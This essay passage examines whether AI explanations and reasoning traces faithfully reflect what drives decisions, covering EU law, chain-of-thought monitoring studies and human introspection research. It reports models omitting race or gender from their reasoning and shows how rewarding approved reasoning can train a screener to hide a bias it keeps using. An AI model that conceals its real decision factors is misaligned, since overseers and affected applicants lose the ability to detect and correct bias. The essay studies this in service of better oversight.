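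Those records contain other people's data, and the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in his summary *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes the CJEU's solution as proceedings behind closed doors, where a court or authority can examine what the applicant can't. She therefore can't verify the account that is easiest for her to understand on her own. She could verify the formula, but the company can't rely on it as an explanation. The CJEU also suggested a middle course of telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A statement such as "With your current address, the score would have been 55" is short, and anyone with access to the system can check it.

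Suppose the agency replaces the points table with a language model, which refuses an application and writes that the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time. She proves that she has lived there for ten years. If the model relied on the reason it gave, running it again with the corrected information should change the outcome. If it relied on her neighbourhood instead, she will probably be refused again, perhaps with another convincing reason, because the one she worked to disprove had not affected the decision.

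The agency can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing one fact at a time and running the model repeatedly, but few applicants could do this. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social ministry, describes an explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. An unfaithful explanation can formally satisfy that prerequisite and still lead an applicant to base her claim on the wrong reason.

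### What the people in charge must be able to do

A recruiter or a hospital manager has to supervise thousands of decisions, not just the one an applicant looks at. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

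*Article 13*, in the same European Commission edition, requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions that come with the system must state its accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must describe features that help explain an output too, but only "where applicable".

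A recruiter could therefore learn where a screener goes wrong without being given a reason for any single score. That knowledge may be what she needs most, as it was for the workers who learned when to distrust Marvin. Explanations can also worsen the bias that Article 14 warns against, since in some experiments they led people to accept more wrong advice.

Neither article sets a test of faithfulness or addresses whether the evidence is what overseers expect. The duty to make correct interpretation possible comes closest to requiring faithfulness. A recruiter who reads that a candidate scored low for lack of experience will misinterpret the score if the real cause was the daily rate.

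These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by these dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

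The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a later chapter of the Act. But the article's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant therefore probably couldn't rely on the right before December 2027, though a court might disagree. The GDPR right that CK used doesn't depend on any of these dates.

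Regulators will be able to examine more than a model's stated reasons. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can carry out inspections, appoint outside experts, and order companies to give access to a system and explain it. A company that gives the Office misleading information risks a fine. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Without such data, an employer may be unable to check whether a screener treats ethnic groups differently, however reasonable the screener's explanations sound.

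### What a reasoning trace can and can't show

A person or a second model can also oversee a reasoning model by reading its reasoning trace while it is running and intervening if something looks wrong. Whether this works depends on what the trace is.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She will write whatever she needs to continue. She may do several calculations in her head and write only the result, and she may use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else.

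A language model produces text in much the same way. In symbols,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is all the text so far, starting with the user's question. M is the model, which takes this text and produces one more token, and ⊕ appends that token. The model's internal calculations don't carry over between steps, except where it can repeat them from the same text. Everything the next step needs must therefore be in the text or recoverable from it.

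Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), a sequence in which each number comes from the earlier ones. A program that writes down each number as it goes needs the first five to get the sixth, which is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, but its output never shows these products. Somebody who sees only the numbers can guess the rule but can't be sure. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

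The written numbers may not mean what they appear to mean. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still arrive at the right answer, 42. Similarly, a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might help a language model continue, yet not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are not faithful explanations, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. The numerical examples show that a useful trace can be incomplete or misleading, but not that the traces of actual models usually are. In the experiments they cite, traces sometimes leave out decisive factors, and models sometimes ignore details of what they have written. An overseer could still learn a lot from traces that are right most of the time, as long as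 she doesn't treat them as a complete record.

The same mechanism is also a reason for optimism. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that readable reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity. A model can do only a limited amount of work per token, so when a task needs more, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Overseers can read those results if the model writes in ordinary language. The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitoring works and take this into account when they train and release models.

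This argument applies best to long and difficult tasks. A model needs hardly any written steps to rate a CV from one to ten. When Gemini scored freelancers, it added a short comment to each score, but nothing about how it works ensured that the comment gave the real reasons. A trace may be little more than another self-explanation when a model makes quick judgements about people, as it does in much of the screening and moderation that organisations now give to language models. An overseer has better reason to read the trace of a model that spends an hour working through a set of accounts.

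### How often reasoning mentions what mattered

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning reveals a known influence on its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint moved a model to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Turpin and colleagues had found similar omissions in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

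A 25% rate is very poor for someone like CK, who has only her own case, but it seems more useful for an overseer who sees many cases. If a hint affects ten decisions and each trace has a 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The overseer could then investigate the remaining decisions by other means.

However, this calculation assumes that omissions are random, and they probably aren't. In the 63 hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks changed by varying the candidate's race or gender, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned either. If each piece of reasoning had a 25% chance of mentioning them, the chance of finding no mention in 63 cases would be less than one in ten million. This was a different model and task, so the rates needn't be equal. But a model that has learned not to cite race or gender may omit them every time, in which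 case reading more traces wouldn't reveal their influence.

A newer study looks for omissions without planting a hint. The researchers behind *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models that answer questions about pictures. They used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each picture. For each pair of pictures, they measured how far the model's answer moved:

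shift = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives answer k before the edit, and qₖ is the probability afterwards. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. The researchers then checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object, and correlated the mentions with the shifts. A positive correlation means that explanations tend to mention the object more often when the shift is larger.

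The explanations didn't reliably identify the objects that affected the answer. Some left out an object whose removal shifted the answer a great deal, while others mentioned objects that hardly mattered. Reasoning before the answer matched these shifts less well than explanations after it. This is surprising given Hong and Roth's finding that reasoning before the answer helped an observer predict the model much more, but the two results are compatible. A model that thinks step by step about a picture may describe most of what is in it, so mentioning an object reveals little about whether it was decisive.

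The same study shows that a faithfulness score can easily give people false reassurance. The researchers also report a simpler measure, which counts a failure only when the removal changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If the removal changes the answer in 10 of 100 pairs and the explanation never mentions the object in those 10, the score is 1 − 10/100, or 90%, even though the explanations missed every change. The researchers therefore also report the share of changed answers for which the explanation mentions the object, which here would be zero. An employer who buys a screener because of its faithfulness score should ask how often the tested change affected the decision.

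Applying these results to reasoning models requires caution, because the researchers switched off the models' own reasoning modes where they could and asked for a visible explanation instead. Their automated procedure also made mistakes. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the detection of mentions was correct in 92%.

Some evidence also favours traces. When Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction tests with reasoning traces in place of the explanations that users normally see, they again concluded that the text helps observers predict a model's answers. Setting the models to reason harder brought only limited gains. These results support using traces to form hypotheses about a model. They are weaker evidence that traces reveal its hidden faults, since an observer can predict most answers correctly without knowing about a factor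 that matters only occasionally.

Overseers can therefore learn more from what appears in a trace than from what is missing. If an employer reads in a trace that a candidate's name makes him a risk, the employer should investigate at once, even though the trace might be wrong about the cause. If names don't come up in any trace, the employer still has to test whether they affect the decision.

### When developers reward good reasons

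A developer could ask reviewers to read a model's reasoning during training and penalize anything objectionable. As with highlights, the model can learn to produce reasoning they accept without changing how it decides.

Suppose that a developer trains a screener on 100 past hiring decisions, some of which favoured candidates with certain names. A model that uses names matches 90 of the past decisions, while one that ignores them matches 88. Names make a difference in 20 cases, and reviewers reject any reasoning that mentions them. The developer gives one point for each matching decision and one for each piece of reasoning that reviewers approve:

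| What the model does | Matching decisions | Approved reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses names and mentions them | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Uses names and gives other reasons | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Ignores names | 88 | 100 | 188 |

The model scores highest if it keeps using names but stops mentioning them. Giving more weight to approved reasoning doesn't change this. If each approval were worth ten points, the totals would be 890, 1,090 and 1,088, so the second kind of model, which uses names without mentioning them, would still score highest. Reviewers would see a large improvement, although the screener's decisions would be as biased as before. Ferreira and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect when they trained a model on human rationales.

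If the developer rewards only the decisions, using names earns 90 points whether or not the model mentions them. The model then has no incentive to hide that it uses names, and an overseer may learn about the problem from its reasoning. But the model is still biased, because ignoring names earns only 88 points. The developer has to change the decisions directly, for example by penalising the model whenever it gives different scores to two applications that differ only in the name. Overseers can then use the reasoning as a partial check on whether this has worked.

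The example is simplified. Real training doesn't always find the most rewarding behaviour, and rewarding good reasons might sometimes improve the decisions too. But there is some evidence of the risk. Levy and colleagues cite a controlled study in which models appeared to follow their developers' goals while leaving undesired topics out of their reasoning.

A developer who leaves the reasoning unrewarded, to avoid making it less truthful, may find that it becomes harder to read. Levy and colleagues point out that a model trained only for right answers can write anything in its trace that helps it reach them, so nothing keeps the text readable. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile partly for this reason. They also warn that training a model to write acceptable final answers may lead it to write acceptable-looking reasoning too, even if no reviewer ever judges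 that reasoning. Future designs might do more of their reasoning internally and less of it in text.

### What the developers report

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it doesn't show automated graders the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. This removes the incentive in the table, at least in its direct form. But OpenAI also said that Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing.

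Keeping graders away from the reasoning was therefore not enough to preserve what overseers could learn from it. The two statements don't establish why. One possibility is indirect pressure of the kind that Korbak and colleagues describe. Another is that a more capable model can do more work in each step, so it has less need to write things down. If the pressure comes from training on final answers, a developer might separate that training from the reasoning more strictly, but better training rules won't bring back written steps if a stronger model simply needs fewer of them.

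Anthropic acknowledged in the 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this statement and offer their own measure partly in response.

Both statements come from the companies that build the models, and outsiders who receive no trace, or only a summary of one, can't easily check them. But the statements go against the companies' own interest, which makes them more believable than reassurance would be. When a hospital or an employer moves to a new version of a model, the answers may improve while the reasoning becomes less informative, and an overseer who reads the traces as before would have no obvious way to notice. She would have to repeat the basic test on the new version by changing a fact that she knows affects the decision and counting how often the reasoning mentions it.

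## Whose expectations count, and what if they are wrong?

An overseer who edits a fact in an application to see whether the score changes must already have a view on whether it should. Recruiters, applicants and regulators may not share that view. They may also be wrong about what their own decisions are based on. A model can also be right because of evidence that none of them would have named.

### The same answer for different reasons

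In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested whether human rationales depend on who gives them. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators and split each group by age, into those below 36 and those above 37. After exclusions, the study had 744 annotators, who each labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported their answers. The texts were customer reviews, excerpts from film reviews and common-sense questions. Each text was annotated by six people, one from each group.

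All six people chose the same label for only 522 of the 1,243 texts. Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on these texts, because people who choose different labels naturally mark different words. The rationales still differed, and on the reviews, young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 transformers on the same tasks and used two attribution methods to find the words each model relied on. On the reviews, these words matched older annotators' rationales better than younger annotators' within each ethnic group, except among White annotators of film reviews. On the common-sense questions, the match showed no large differences between groups. A model that matched a group's labels didn't necessarily match its rationales, so an employer who compared only accuracy between groups could miss a difference in how well the model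 matched their rationales.

The gap is modest, though. Averaged over the 16 models, the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 in token F1, which measures overlap with human rationales. The models didn't match any group's rationales closely, with an average overlap of 0.29. Because each text had only one annotator per group, the study also can't show whether two young Black readers would agree with each other more than with anyone else. It largely replicated Prasad and colleagues' finding that larger models match human rationales less well, although one attribution method gave the opposite result on the common-sense questions.

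Someone's demographic group is an unreliable guide to what they think. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that demographic information improves predictions of annotators' hate speech labels in some settings and acts as noise in others. One condition for improvement was that the annotators in the training data resembled those in the test data.

Individuals also have their own habits of explanation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations of natural language inference labels into eight kinds, such as pointing out that the text doesn't mention something. One annotator drew inferences from knowledge of the world in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. Even when four annotators all chose the same label, only 76% of pairs gave the same kind of explanation in one dataset, and 62% in another.

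In one of their examples, a text says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. Annotators had to decide whether this contradicts the claim that the hunches were unrealistic. One said it does, because someone who writes about a topic probably knows enough to guess sensibly. Another agreed, but only because the text never calls the hunches unrealistic. A third also noted that the text doesn't say whether they were realistic, but chose "neutral". Cases like the last two, where people share a reason but choose different labels, may be rarer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares judgements about texts with judgements about pictures, found 14 among 850 pairs of explanations.

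An employer who collects one rationale for each CV gets only one of several reasonable standards, even if all the recruiters would have made the same decision.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Researchers often merge different opinions into one standard. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that decide labels by simple majority. More than half of the datasets don't report the annotators' demographics. For rationales, researchers usually keep a word if more than half of the annotators marked it.

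Suppose ten annotators read the comment "That idiot is surprisingly articulate", written about a Black politician. All ten call it offensive. Eight mark "idiot". The other two have heard this kind of compliment before and mark "surprisingly articulate". Two models also call the comment offensive, but model A relies only on "idiot" while model B relies equally on "surprisingly" and "articulate". These are the correlations between each model's word scores and the human standard:

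| Human standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| Average of all ten annotators | 0.95 | −0.11 |
| The two annotators alone | −0.41 | 1.00 |

The vote deletes the two annotators' words, while the average keeps them with a weight of 0.2 each. Model A still looks almost perfect under the average, but it may miss a later comment that calls a Black politician surprisingly articulate without also calling him an idiot. Separate scores for each group of annotators would reveal the problem, but only if someone recorded which group each annotator belonged to.

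Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tried alternatives to the vote. They trained models to detect hate speech while guiding their attention with different versions of the human rationales. One score in their results measures agreement with the majority's label, and another measures agreement with the whole spread of annotators' labels. For one method on English posts, the scores were:

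| Words that guide the model | Majority label | Spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words most annotators marked | 0.696 | 0.644 |
| Words any annotator marked | 0.674 | 0.692 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.659 | 0.676 |

Including everyone's words made the model slightly worse at predicting the majority's label and better at predicting the spread of labels. But random words also predicted the spread better than the majority's rationale did, so most of that improvement may be unrelated to the minority's reasons. On Portuguese comments, human rationales and random words gave the same accuracy, 90.4%. These results come from single training runs, but they add to the evidence that human rationales often help models less than one would hope.

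### Laypeople, experts and the people affected

A developer could decide whose expectations matter most instead of averaging them. Sevastjanova and El-Assady list developers, business owners, decision-makers, regulators and the people affected as groups who need explanations of a model, and argue that their backgrounds shape what they expect. Even among linguists, those who study theory and those who build software may disagree about whether very common words such as "the" matter to a task.

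Laypeople are a sensible source for how ordinary readers will understand something, such as whether a review is positive. Experts are better when the right evidence is a matter of fact. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which a survey of the public might not have revealed. Experts may also agree more. The rationales of the two experts who marked the Portuguese comments had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.49 for the three annotators of the English posts. However, the tasks were different, and experts can agree because they share training.

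Expertise in hate speech and experience of being its target can lead to different standards. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both had received training. The paper itself studies reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. An outsider may mark the slur as the reason to remove a post, while a member looks at who is speaking and to whom. But members also differ in how they feel about these words, and the researchers expected low agreement within communities, so asking the people affected adds knowledge that others lack but doesn't produce a single standard.

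Whose expectations should count depends on whether they are about what predicts an outcome or about what one person may fairly hold against another. Medical training, for example, gives a doctor no special authority over whether it is fair to consider an applicant's postcode.

Disagreement matters less under a narrower standard that only rules out reasons nearly everyone would reject. People who disagree about which words make a comment offensive may still agree that some words don't. In the example, nobody marked "That" or "is", so a model that relied on those two words would fail by everyone's standard. A hiring tool that marks down the word "women" would fail by nearly everyone's. Recruiters and freelancers might honestly disagree about other cases, such as the Gemini screener's penalty for low daily rates. Somebody has to decide those cases, and people can contest the decision only if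 they know whose expectations it followed.

### How well people know their own reasons

Even one person's explanation of her own decision may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

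In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and appearance, and said that these had lowered their opinion of him. Since his accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, their low opinion of him must have made them dislike his accent and appearance. A recruiter who says that a candidate's manner put her off could be making the same mistake.

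Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their judgements by naming a cause that seems plausible, not by observing the real one. People's explanations will then be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Some of the best evidence comes from a study in which readers said that a description of a messy crib had increased the emotional impact of a passage from a novel, although removing the description made no detectable difference. People who had read the passage without it predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported. If this theory is right, people's explanations, like a model's, can be plausible without being faithful.

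These studies don't show how common such mistakes are, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also admit that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The experiments on choice blindness seem even more damaging. In the first, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, were handed the photograph and explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from those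 for real ones in certainty, specificity or emotion.

People who go along with a swap may still remember what they originally thought. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces and then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered number in only 3% of cases. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil measurements that people detect swaps without saying so.

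The best evidence that people know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people know something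 about their decisions that they couldn't get from general theories of what influences choices.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The 2025 participants reported on attributes that the researchers had given them and that anyone would expect to matter. They didn't have to notice an influence outside the list, such as the position of the stockings. Similarly, a recruiter can probably say that she gives experience more weight than the daily rate, but her account may leave out the effect of a candidate's name.

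*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study tested whether people know what caused their decision, rather than whether they can observe the process of deciding. This may be a good defense of introspection, but anyone comparing a model with a recruiter needs to know what influenced the recruiter, and the objection doesn't show that her rationale accurately describes how she decides.

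How much it matters if people are wrong about their own reasons depends on what "expect" means. If a model should use the factors that people use themselves, researchers would do better to vary the CVs and measure how recruiters respond than to ask for rationales. If it should use the factors that people think it ought to use, a rationale doesn't have to describe how anyone actually decides, because a recruiter can be wrong about why she rejected a candidate and still be right that his name shouldn't count.

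### Is it fair to ask more of a machine?

If people can't reliably say why they made a decision, it may seem unfair to demand that software do so. Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2019 in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, where they called it a double standard to demand deeper transparency from algorithms than from people. We expect a judge to give reasons in everyday terms, not to describe what her neurons did, even though her reasons may omit biases she doesn't know she has. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of this everyday kind should be enough for algorithms too.

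They have a point about omissions. Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender when these had changed its hiring decisions, and the people in the stocking study denied that position had influenced them. But people don't judge human hiring only by employers' stated reasons. Researchers also run field experiments with equally qualified candidates of different gender or origin. Holding people and machines to the same standard would mean testing both this way. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini score thousands of profiles, more than any recruiter would agree to score. Because a model is so much easier to test, it is reasonable to ask more of it.

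A shared model can also do more harm than an individual with the same faults. Suppose ten recruiters at different companies each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject him is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten companies instead use one screener that wrongly rejects only 20% of good candidates but always gives the same person the same score, the chance that all ten reject him is 20%. The screener is more accurate than any of the recruiters, yet far more good candidates are rejected by all ten companies. Derek Mobley complained that dozens of employers using the same software had turned him down. If his allegations are true, this effect makes his complaint more serious.

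Both arguments justify testing machines more thoroughly than people, but they don't show that a machine has to rely on the evidence a person would use.

### Right for reasons nobody expected

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a satisfying explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths, although doctors had expected them to save lives. London concludes that developers should establish a system's accuracy for a specific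 use, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

The usual reply is that tests cover only the cases somebody tried. If a model makes no serious mistake on n randomly chosen cases, its true error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

at the conventional 95% level of confidence. This is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, the model could still fail one patient in 1,000. If only 30 of those patients had asthma, it could fail almost one in ten patients with asthma.

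More records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. A trial that used the model's ratings to decide who got extra care would have revealed it, but patients might have died as a result. A doctor's objection could prevent such deaths. London's comparison with drugs does, however, call for trials of a model in use, because the evidence for a drug comes from patients who took it. That is a much stricter standard than accuracy on old records.

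A test also gives misleading scores if its answer key is wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues, who questioned claims that models beat people on language benchmarks, found one such error. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the listed answer is yes, even though the accompanying text explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. A model that has learned such errors scores higher on these items than a person who reads carefully. A hiring model's answer key may consist of past hiring decisions, whose errors are much harder to spot.

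Unexpected reasons matter least when someone can verify the result. Suppose an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however strangely the system found it. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended. She may also want to understand the idea behind the proof, but being surprised by it is not evidence that it is wrong.

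Hiring is close to the opposite case. Suppose a screener selects 100 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 80 do well. The employer sees a success rate of 80%, but its records would look the same whether 90 or 700 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. Similarly, a benefits office may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant appeals.

### When expected reasons matter more

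When nobody can verify the result, one of the few things left to check is what the model relied on. An employer will never see how the rejected applicants would have performed, but can find out whether the screener rejected them for lack of experience or for asking too little money. This can expose some decisions that were probably wrong, although it doesn't prove that the others were right.

Expected reasons also matter more when a model's inputs change. An employer who knows why experience helps in a job can judge whether it will still help when the job changes. If a model relies on a pattern that nobody understands, nobody can say when the pattern will stop working, so past accuracy becomes a poor guide once the applicants or jobs change. The experiments on training with rationales suggest that relying on expected evidence doesn't reliably make a model more robust. But when a model relies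 on evidence people expect, they have some idea of when to test it again.

Some decisions also involve a duty to the person concerned, which accuracy alone can't fulfil. Imagine a benefits model that infers how much support a claimant should get from her postcode and type of phone, and is right 98% of the time. Under the rules, the amount depends on her income and rent, which the model doesn't use. Even if the amount is correct, nobody has assessed her claim. If she asks why her neighbour gets more, the office can tell her only that people with her postcode and phone usually get less.
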